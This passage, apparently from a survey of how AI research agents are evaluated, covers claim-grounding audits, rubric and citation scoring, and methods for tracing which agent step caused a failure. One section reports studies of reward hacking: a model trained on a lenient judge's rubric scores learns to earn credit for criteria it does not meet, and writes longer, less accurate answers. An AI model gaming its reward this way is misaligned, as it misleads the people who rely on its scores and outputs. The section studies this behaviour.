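The auditor confirmed 43% to 91% of the ungrounded claims as true, depending on the configuration, so an evaluator who treated every ungrounded claim as false would often be wrong. Someone who needs to trace a figure to its source would still want to know which claims are ungrounded.

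The results also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. With the Pi harness, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest grounded rate of all 18 configurations, and only 0.62% of its claims were hallucinated. But it averaged 127 claims per response, and 41.7% of its responses contained at least one hallucinated claim. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 32 claims per response, and only two of its 230 responses contained a hallucinated claim, although it had a larger share of ungrounded claims than DeepSeek.

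The harness strongly affected grounding. Claude Opus 5.5 had 85.7% of its claims grounded with the Pi harness and 43.7% with DSH, and a third of its DSH responses had no recorded tool calls. Zhou and colleagues compared three models on three harnesses and found that the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation in verified but ungrounded claims, while the model accounted for 8.8%. Each harness had its own instructions and tools, so the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible.

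The very low grounded rates for DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro should be read with more caution, because the auditor had only partial records of their work. A claim may have come from a page missing from the record, much as support for Cochran's RAG claims lay beyond the cut. Missing records can also raise the hallucination rate, since a false claim copied from an unrecorded source counts as hallucinated instead of grounded.

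For the same reason, the hallucination rate undercounts errors. Gemini 4 Argon had about 45 hallucinated claims, but the auditor also refuted 38 of its grounded claims, so the rate omits nearly half of the errors found. The benchmark's overall quality score can deduct points for both kinds of error. These deductions moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Pi from first place to fourth and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex CLI from fifth to first.

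Financial experts agreed with the auditor on about 92% of the sampled claims in each stage. The auditor runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is related to the model used in four of the configurations. Zhou and colleagues tested for bias toward related models by using a judge model from another company, but only on the quality criteria, not on the claim audit.

As questions became harder, grounding also improved while accuracy fell. Averaged over the configurations, about 36% of claims on the benchmark's two easier levels were verified but ungrounded, compared with 13% to 16% on the two harder levels. However, a larger share of responses on the harder levels contained a hallucinated claim. The agents probably answered many simple questions from memory and mostly got them right.

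## Rubric scores for long research reports

Checking an answer claim by claim doesn't detect what the answer leaves out, so a report on a medical treatment could pass without mentioning side effects. A rubric can include a criterion for side effects, so that a report loses marks for omitting them. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests and used them to grade three commercial deep research systems.

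Each request has 20 to 43 criteria. One expert drafted the request and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made final changes. None of them used a language model to write criteria. "Expert" here means someone with a strong scientific or technical background and skill at designing such tasks, not a specialist in the subject of each request.

The criteria fall into six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a criterion |
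|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | What the user asks for | Compares two options and recommends one |
| Implicit requirements | What an informed reader would expect anyway | Mentions a treatment's side effects |
| Synthesis | Connections between sources | Identifies trends across several studies |
| References | Citations and evidence | Cites key papers and links claims to them |
| Communication | Clarity, organisation and tone | Avoids jargon in a post for general readers |
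| Instruction following | Limits that the user sets | Omits a topic the user excluded |

Each criterion has a weight $w_r$ between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark mandatory criteria, and negative weights apply to faults such as factual errors or digressions. A judge model decides whether the report satisfies the criterion fully ($m_r = 1$), partially ($m_r = 0.5$) or not at all ($m_r = 0$). The score is

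$$
S = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, m_r}{\sum_{r:\, w_r > 0} w_r}.
$$

Binary grading counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". For a negative criterion, which describes a fault, this means a report that only partly has the fault receives no penalty.

### Scores and agreement with experts

| System | Three-level score | Binary score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% | 7,519 words |
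| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% | 6,270 words |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% | 1,829 words |

Among reports from Gemini and OpenAI, longer ones scored somewhat higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because longer reports cover more criteria, though they can't rule out that judges favour length. Longer reports also usually make more claims that need support.

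Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on the same benchmark in *Dr.Credit* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 58.0%, GPT-5.6-luna 56.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 51.5%. These models had only a search tool and a page reader, so the results don't show how current commercial research systems would score.

Missed implicit requirements and weak synthesis accounted for 45% to 50% of the failed criteria in the 2025 test. References accounted for a much smaller share, but this doesn't show that the references were good, because each dimension's share depends on how many criteria it has. If a report fails five implicit criteria and its only references criterion, references account for 17% of its failures, even though it failed everything in that dimension.

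Nine experts also graded the 303 reports. The three judge models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against the experts' verdicts under binary grading, but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating reports better. However, some of the gap is automatic, because binary grading merges "partially" with "not satisfied" and so removes every disagreement between those two labels.

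Agreement also depended on the wording of the criteria. Including short examples in a criterion raised binary agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria to make them more detailed, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56.

### What a citation check leaves out

Rubrics cover several faults that a citation check can't detect. For example, Gao and colleagues got near-perfect citation scores with copied sentences that left out most of the expected content. A rubric would have caught that omission.

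Rubrics can also assess reasoning. A recommendation based on five sources may appear in none of them, so a citation check either skips it or marks it unsupported. With a rubric, a grader can judge whether the recommendation follows from the facts in the report. The three systems' scores fell as requests required more reasoning steps that build on earlier ones, a weakness that a check of individual citations could easily miss.

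Rubrics are less informative about the citations themselves. The references dimension of ResearchRubrics is described as covering whether citations are relevant and support the claims. But the judge's prompt contains only the report and a criterion, and instructs the judge to rely on nothing else. The judge can therefore check that a report cites suitable-looking papers next to its claims, but can't open those papers to see whether they support the claims. The "ceremonial citations" that Yle's reviewers found in news answers could pass such a test.

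### Quality and citation support as two scores

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures report quality and citation support separately. It has 100 tasks from specialists in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese.

The quality score is called RACE. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes criteria for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, and decides how much each should count. It then grades the report and a reference report on these criteria. If their weighted totals are $Q$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}$, the score is

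$$
\text{RACE} = 100 \cdot \frac{Q}{Q + Q_{\text{ref}}},
$$

so a report as good as the reference gets 50. The researchers clean the citation formatting out of each report first, because long citations can distort the judge's grades.

The citation score, FACT, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract each cited statement with its web address and remove duplicates. The model then checks whether the text of the page supports the statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of statement-address pairs in which the page supports the statement, and *effective citations* is the average number of such pairs per report. The table shows seven of the 16 systems.

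| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

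Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonar Reasoning Pro are half a point apart on RACE, but their citation accuracy differs by 54 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the most accurate citations of the 16 systems and the lowest RACE score. The correlation between the two scores across the 16 systems is about −0.26, which is too weak to establish a relationship in such a small sample. One system examined later combined a competitive RACE score with a citation recall of 7.1%.

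The number of citations matters as well as their accuracy. The published averages imply that a Gemini report had roughly 137 pairs, about 25 of them unsupported, while a Perplexity report had about 35 pairs, three or four of them unsupported. Gemini's reports contained more supported statements than any other system's, but also far more bad citations than Perplexity's.

Sharma and colleagues discuss this trade-off using the same figures for Gemini and Perplexity. These figures match the FACT results, so they seem to describe the reports in DeepResearch Bench, not those graded with ResearchRubrics.

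Both scores have weaknesses. The reference reports for RACE came from Gemini's research system, which may have helped Gemini rank first. FACT evaluates only statements with a citation.

### A high score with six unsupported claims

In an invented example, a town council asks for a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and a judge grades the report on four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
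|---|---|---|
| Compares the costs of diesel and electric buses | 3 | yes |
| Explains how the town would charge the buses | 2 | yes |
| Recommends one option and gives reasons | 2 | yes |
| Considers the buses' range in winter | 1 | no |

The report scores 7/8, or 87.5%. Its sources support only four of its ten factual claims. The other six include both cost figures, but the judge passes the first criterion because the report compares costs.

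| Change to the grading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3 + 2 + 2) / 8 | 87.5% |
| Add a negative criterion for unsupported figures, weight −3 | (7 − 3) / 8 | 50% |
| Give the judge the true costs, so it rejects the first criterion | (2 + 2) / 8 | 50% |
| Report a separate support score | 4 / 10 | 87.5% for content, 40% for support |
| Use the lower of the two scores | min(87.5%, 40%) | 40% |

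The negative criterion works only if the judge can tell that the figures lack support, which it can't do from the report alone. The criterion also deducts the same three points for one unsupported figure as for six.

A more specific negative criterion is easier to apply. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, have a model search for evidence before it writes a rubric. One of their example criteria is that a response should not make a particular false claim about how much computation attention requires. A judge can check this without opening a source, but it catches only errors the criterion's writer anticipated. In their scoring, a response also earns the point if it never mentions the subject.

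When the judge has the true costs, it detects the two wrong figures but not the other four unsupported claims, because no rubric criterion covers those four. Only the separate support score reflects all six unsupported claims.

Real systems show a similar split. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results on AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature with separate rubric and citation scores. Perplexity Deep Research scored 91.6 on the rubric, with a citation precision of 47.3% and a recall of 37.6%. Ai2 ScholarQA, a system built for such questions, scored lower on the rubric, at 88.1, but had a citation precision of 92.4% and a recall of 81.2%. But Perplexity's citation accuracy was 90.2% on FACT, so its low precision here may depend on the questions or on how the benchmark collects and grades citations.

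### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A model trained on such a score can learn to do this regularly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models regraded the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table shows how often all three marked these criteria as unmet.

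| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Both judges gave wrong credit for similar reasons. In about a third of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the response met only some of them. In another third, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had stated it. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the same problem during training by measuring how often a stronger judge rejects criteria that the training judge passes.

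Even with the stronger training judge, models grading by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models grading without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. All the criteria in their data had positive weights, so none directly deducted points for an error.

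The reported link between longer answers and lower quality is a correlation. The models also had no documents to answer from, so the experiment concerns factual correctness rather than whether sources support the claims. But the same reward could plausibly increase unsupported claims in research reports, where adding a paragraph that the sources don't support may still satisfy another criterion.

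### Giving the judge the evidence

DeepRubric, the system by Zhu and colleagues, collects evidence before it writes the research request. A model starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, divides it into narrower questions and retrieves documents for each. It then uses these documents to write a request and a rubric with seven criteria on average. About 58% of the criteria are factual and the rest concern reasoning. For each factual criterion, the judge sees the supporting evidence along with the report, so it can reject a wrong figure.

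The evidence comes from the rubric, not from the page the report cites, so a report with the right figure and a citation to the wrong page can still meet the criterion. This part of the score does not cover claims outside the seven criteria.

To test the rubrics, the researchers replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. A judge then scored the original and altered versions. It failed to score the original higher in 46 cases (6.1%) with DeepRubric's criteria and in 99 cases (13.2%) with criteria that a model wrote from the request and search results.

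These miss rates are for whole reports rather than individual errors. Suppose every altered report had four errors, and the judge had an independent chance $d$ of lowering the score for each. The judge would miss all four with probability $(1-d)^4$. A miss rate of 6.1% would then mean that $d$ is only about 50%, and a rate of 13.2% would mean about 40%. A judge using DeepRubric's criteria may therefore miss many individual errors.

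The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with these rubrics. Half of the reward came from the rubric, 20% from citations, 20% from format and 10% from using the search tools enough. Of the citation reward, 60% depended on whether the cited text supported each claim and was relevant to it, and the rest on factors such as how evenly the citations were spread. Support for individual claims therefore determined at most 12% of the total reward.

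Under these weights, finding support for all six unsupported claims in the bus report would raise the reward by about 0.07 (0.12 × 0.6). Adding a passage on winter range, a minor point, would raise it by almost as much, about 0.06 (0.5 × 1/8).

On AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, reinforcement learning raised the model's citation precision from 83.9% to 91.5% and its recall from 61.4% to 72.2%, but the separate citation reward could explain these gains. DR Tulu, a model of the same size trained with other rubrics, had lower precision (88.6%) but higher recall (73.7%). When the researchers compared rubrics using the same requests and keeping the rest of the reward the same, DeepRubric's led to higher overall scores. The published comparison doesn't separate citation support from other qualities.

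### Limiting credit by support

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses judges that give credit for content a response doesn't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

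They measured this with 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion. After GPT-5.5 deleted the content that the criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference, especially for GPT-4o-mini.

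In MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The criterion receives the lowest of the three, so good coverage can't make up for poor support. The judge also gives the whole response a support score $U$ and a quality score $V$, which is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. If $S$ is the weighted rubric score, the rubric part of the reward is

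$$
R = \min(S,\, U) \cdot \frac{1 + V}{2}.
$$

If the judge accepted the bus report's three criteria in full but found that only four of its ten claims had support, $S$ would be 0.875 and $U$ would be 0.4. With $V = 1$, the reward would be 0.4, and extra content would not raise it until support improved. This reward is much stricter than DeepRubric's weighted average, but it depends on one overall judgement instead of a count of claims. "Support" is also broader here than in a citation check, because some tasks allow the judge to accept reliable general knowledge as evidence.

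Fan and Yoon tested the method on medical questions and images, not research reports. Without the coverage and support checks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.22 points lower on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical conversations, and a version that reads images scored 2.59 points lower on a dental X-ray benchmark. Each difference is between single training runs, so chance could explain some of it. Both benchmarks measure how well the model does the task, not how many of its claims lack support.

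Researchers could test whether such rewards reduce unsupported claims by training the same model with and without the support terms, having both versions write reports from the same documents, and checking every claim. The main results for DeepRubric and MetaRubric don't include this comparison.

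## Finding the first error in a finished transcript

Checking every claim in a report can show which ones lack support, but not which step of the work went wrong. In a multi-agent system, several model-driven agents take turns, and dozens of steps may lie between the question and the answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can read the transcript of a failed task and name the agent and step responsible.

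### The earliest correction that would have worked

A transcript may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. Zhang and colleagues look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the task recorded in transcript $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the transcript that would have resulted from a correct action at step $t$. The decisive error is at step

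$$
t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \,\},
$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark in which a system had to count the films common to two rankings.

| Step | What happened | Would correcting this step have given the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A browsing agent retrieved a table with "Demon Slayer" tenth in the domestic ranking and "Wonder Woman 1984" just below it | There is nothing to correct |
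| 16 | Another agent compared the rankings, but put "Wonder Woman 1984" in the domestic top ten and left out "Demon Slayer" | Yes, the count would have been six |
| 19 | The system answered that the rankings share five films | Yes, but step 16 came earlier |

The error is therefore in step 16. The table from step 12 was correct, and step 19 only used the result of the mistaken comparison. Someone who checked step 19 against step 16 alone would find nothing wrong, because the count of five does follow from that comparison.

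### The data and three ways of reading it

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their transcripts have at most 10 steps. The other 58 transcripts have 5 to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of realistic tasks that often require web searches.

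Three experts spent 84 hours in total annotating the transcripts. Each labelled a third of them and marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. Annotation was slow partly because they had to revisit websites to see whether a browsing agent had overlooked information or the page had never contained it.

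Zhang and colleagues compared three methods:

- *Whole transcript.* The model reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step.* The model receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search.* The model decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

The table gives GPT-4o's results when it did not know the correct answer to the original question.

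| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole transcript was clearly the best way to find the agent that made the error. All three methods did worse than guessing at finding the exact step in the short transcripts. On the long ones, the percentages correspond to only two, five and four correct answers, which is weak evidence about which method is best.

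Knowing the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy on the short transcripts from 15.3% to 25.5%. The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for agents with the whole-transcript method and 14.2% for steps with the step-by-step method, are averages over the conditions with and without the answer.

Accuracy fell as transcripts grew longer, and was close to zero for all three methods on transcripts of 93 steps or more. The results were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One transcripts, each method attributed failures to the browsing agent most often, as the human annotators did.

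### Results from 2026

DeFA, the method by Deng and colleagues, first maps which steps use the output of earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces how their effects spread, and has a model choose the decisive error. The next table compares DeFA with the three original methods on all 184 transcripts, using the model GLM-5.2 throughout.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within one step |
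|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% |

When GLM-5.2 read the whole transcript, 29% of its answers were exactly one step off. The other two models in the comparison showed the same pattern. The models may have miscounted the steps or named the step just before or after the error. Exact accuracy therefore understates how useful the method would be to a developer, who would probably check the neighbouring steps too.

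With a plain prompt, the strongest models come fairly close to DeFA. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on what appears to be half of the data. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short transcripts and Claude Opus 5 in 50.8%. Both found it in 35.7% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 also named the right agent in 82.1% of the long transcripts.

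Zheng and colleagues argue that small models hold more information about the error than their answers show. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise the decisive step from a model's hidden states. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short transcripts, while the model named it in at most 14.3%, depending on the prompt. But only the probe learned from labelled transcripts, and it may have picked up the annotators' habits, such as where they tend to place errors, much as a detector trained on RAGTruth seems to have learned that dataset's labelling.

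### When the failure is a plausible wrong answer

Who&When covers any kind of failure, but *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers only tasks that end in a plausible answer. It counts a transcript as hallucinated if the answer differs from the reference, whether or not the evidence supports that answer. Of its 693 transcripts, which average 7.6 steps, 443 are hallucinated. In each of these, a model must find the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer.

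The table shows how often models found the right step, depending on where the error arose. A random guess would be right 8.7% of the time.

| Source of the error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 54.9% |
| Incorrect messages from the user | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Planning | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 11.6% |
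| All | 41.1% | 35.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result of the 13 models when they read the whole transcript at once. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read step by step, though this took more than three times as much input text.

These scores are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary sample, because Liu and colleagues left out most of the easy cases. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label every transcript, then removed the transcripts on which all four agreed.

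### Later steps that look worse than the error

One explanation for these low scores is that an early mistake can look harmless compared with the errors it causes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *downstream contamination*. In its example from Who&When, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The agent spends the following steps trying to recover and goes wrong again. A grader who looks for the worst step will probably pick one of these attempts instead of the click.

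Their method, SOAP, scores each step by how far a model's hidden states for it depart from patterns common in other failed transcripts. It then adds to the score of an earlier step if later, suspicious steps drew on it:

$$
\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i.
$$

Here $S_i$ is the step's own score, $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by their attention to step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose a transcript ends with a wrong click that scores 0.4 and a failed retry that scores 0.7. With $\gamma = 1$, the click's score rises to 1.1, and the retry's score stays at 0.7 because no step follows it.

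With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the short Who&When transcripts and 34.5% of the long ones. The best competing method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. This gain is only indirect evidence for contamination, since it could also come from how SOAP scores individual steps. DeFA tests this more directly. When Deng and colleagues removed the links that show how errors spread, accuracy fell, even though the model still chose from the same steps.

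A direct test would be to count the wrong guesses that fall before and after the decisive error. If contamination causes them, most should fall after it.

The step-by-step method should avoid contamination because the model never sees later steps. It found the exact step more often than reading the whole transcript did, both for GPT-5 on AgentHallu and for GLM-5.2 on Who&When. But the shorter inputs may also have made the task easier, and most of the answers were still wrong. A model that reads this way can make errors that contamination can't explain, such as stopping too early at a mistake that another agent later repairs.

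### More than one defensible cause

Some of the "wrong" answers may also be reasonable. *MP-Bench*, the benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), contains 289 transcripts. For each transcript, three experts separately marked every step they thought contributed to the failure, and they did not have to agree. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

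The experts may disagree because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. One who thinks the system should have searched the web first will see starting with code as a mistake. Another may accept the code and blame a later step.

These figures don't show how often experts would disagree about the decisive error. MP-Bench's annotators had to mark all the contributing steps, and people can agree on the earliest serious mistake while marking different steps after it. AgentHallu provides better evidence, because its annotators each had to name one responsible step. They agreed 77.9% of the time before any discussion. However, they had seen suggestions from language models, which may have raised agreement, as GPT-4o's labels seem to have done for the assessors at NIST.

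MP-Bench argues that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. Its own evaluation runs a model three times, ranks the steps by how often the model names them, and compares this ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on transcripts from automatically generated systems and 0.44 on those from Magentic-One. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13.

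That is well above chance, but it doesn't show that the models are good at finding the first error. The measure gives partial credit for naming any step that an expert marked, so its values aren't comparable with exact accuracy. In and colleagues also report that repeated runs of one model disagree with each other in much the same way as the experts do. They treat this as a sign that the model captures several perspectives, but the runs would also disagree if the model were unsure.

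Ambiguity therefore explains part of the low accuracy, but probably not most of it. If 77.9% is a fair estimate of human agreement, a model that found the right step 41.1% of the time on the same benchmark could still have improved a lot.

### Claims with no earlier source

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a tool that developers can use to trace a false sentence back through the transcript. The tool estimates which earlier messages the sentence drew on, mostly by measuring attention, then repeats the search for each of those messages until it reaches something that a user or the system's designer wrote.

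In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will pay a full refund. A single search points to the message just before it, which confirms a cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Repeating the search leads back through the assistant's decision on eligibility to the health reason the customer gave. On conversations with retail and airline assistants, repeating the search raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. Language models produced the reference answers, although people checked a sample of them.

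Tang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of false statement:

| Kind | Example | Can it be traced? |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted value | A tool gives an appointment's end as 2:00 AM, and the assistant writes 2:00 PM | Yes, to the tool's output |
| Outdated instruction | A user asks to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel, but the assistant cancels the flight and reports this | Yes, to the first request |
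| Invention | No earlier message supports the statement | No |

An invented claim has no earlier source to find. Tokengeist would probably still return some messages as sources, because by default it keeps the highest-scoring messages, however low their scores. A person can show that a claim distorts a value by finding that value, but to show that a claim is invented, they have to search everything the agent had read.

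This is less of a problem when the task is to name the step with the first error. If an agent invents a figure at step 8 and later agents repeat it, the answer is step 8, even though the transcript doesn't show why the agent invented it. The difficulty therefore affects tracing more than it affects scores on Who&When.

Errors of omission may matter more in tool use. AgentHallu's tool-use category includes cases in which an agent fails to call a tool it needs, so the reader has to notice a missing step. Liu and colleagues suggest that models score low on tool use because they have trouble keeping track of how each call changes the state of the environment. They don't specifically blame omissions for the low scores.

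### A reader reruns nothing

The decisive error is defined by what would have happened if one step had been different, but a transcript records only what did happen. The annotators of Who&When had to infer the other outcome, and so does a model that reads the transcript. DeFA prompts its model to consider whether a corrected step would have led to success, but the answer is still a judgement.

The two benchmarks also differ in what they assume happens after a mistake is corrected. In AgentHallu, the system continues from the corrected step and may make new mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means everything after the correction would go right, so the earliest mistake in every failed transcript would be decisive, even if another agent had already repaired it. Their annotators presumably used common sense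 instead, but the definition sets no limit on how far to adjust later actions.

Rerunning the system would help, as it did when Bronder replayed conversations from a saved state. However, agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so a single rerun isn't enough. One would have to run the system many times from step $t$, with and without the correction, and compare how often it succeeds:

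$$
\text{effect of step } t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{not corrected}).
$$

Suppose the system succeeds in 90% of runs with the correction and 30% without it. The correction then raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, so the step clearly matters. If the system instead succeeds in 80% of runs without the correction, the increase is only 10 points, and the original failure was mostly due to chance. In both cases, a single corrected rerun would probably succeed and make the step look decisive.

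Planting the errors also reduces the uncertainty. Models find the errors much more often in *Who&When Pro*, a later benchmark that does this. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 found the right step in 69.7% of 300 text transcripts when it read each one whole, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark. DeFA reached 80.3%, compared with 52.7% on the original. Clearer labels may be one reason, but planted errors may also be easier to spot, and the new benchmark accepts several answers for some transcripts. The comparison doesn't separate these effects.

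### From failed tasks to unsupported claims

By definition, a transcript has a decisive error only if the task failed. A research report can contain many unsupported claims and still count as a success. The invented report on electric buses scored 87.5% on its rubric although six of its ten claims lacked support. If that score counts as success, then $Z(\tau) = 0$ and the transcript has no decisive error.

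One could instead apply the definition to each claim separately, so that each unsupported claim in the report is its own failure. The bus report then has six failures, which may all come from one bad search or from six different steps.

It is also less clear what counts as a correction. A wrong count of films has one right value, but a writer can fix an unsupported claim by deleting it, weakening it or finding a source for it. If deletion counts, correcting the final draft always works. If finding a source counts, an early search that didn't find one may be marked as the first error, even if the search was reasonable.

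A right answer doesn't rule out unsupported claims either. AgentHallu checks only whether the answer is right, so it would count a transcript as free of hallucination even if the answer was a lucky guess, like Qwen's in Bronder's tasks.

Some findings probably carry over. Long transcripts should make unsupported claims harder to trace too, and a model will probably identify the responsible agent more often than the exact step. Developers may also learn more from patterns across many reports than from any single diagnosis.

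Unsupported claims are in one way easier to trace than failed tasks. A reader can see that step 16 misread the film table by comparing the two, without rerunning the system or knowing that the answer is six. The same kind of comparison can find the first step where a claim departs from its evidence. The reader needs a rerun only to learn whether getting that step right would have changed the final report.

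## Auditing every step of a research agent's work

Comparing each step with its evidence by hand would take days for a trajectory with dozens of searches. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (January 2026, since revised) automated the comparison in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*. They used DeepHalluBench, their benchmark of 100 research queries, to audit the deep research products of Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source system from Salesforce.

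### Rebuilding the work from the screen

The commercial products mostly show their work on a web page, where plans, notes and links run together. Zhan and colleagues wrote programs to read these pages and had a language model sort the text into loops. In each loop, the system plans, searches, and summarises what it found. They treated the final report as the last summary.

A language model then splits the summaries into atomic claims, the plans into single actions, and the user's query into *restrictions*, which are the separate conditions an answer must meet. For example, a request for full-time jobs in Seattle has one restriction on hours and another on place.

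The prompt for splitting text into claims leaves out speculative statements. "This approach likely improved performance by 15%" yields no claim, but a similar sentence without "likely" does. A system that hedges its guesses will therefore score better than one that states them as facts, even if neither has evidence.

### Four categories of failure

| Category | What goes wrong | What the score measures |
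|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The sources don't support a claim | Share of claims that are fabricated or misattributed |
| Noise-induced | The system retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it | Amount and relevance of the ignored evidence, compared with the worst possible case |
| Intent | The plan departs from the query or omits one of its restrictions | Share of actions that deviate, plus share of restrictions neglected |
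| Propagation | A planned action builds on an earlier unsupported claim | Share of actions that do so |

Zhan and colleagues call all four hallucination, but only the grounding score measures unsupported claims. A report that doesn't account for the user's wish for full-time work may still have a source for every sentence.

The intent score adds a share of actions to a share of restrictions, so the total isn't a share of anything. An earlier version of the paper also ranked the systems by the average of the four scores. The latest version compares the systems on each measure separately, which is more informative.

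### Separating misattribution from fabrication

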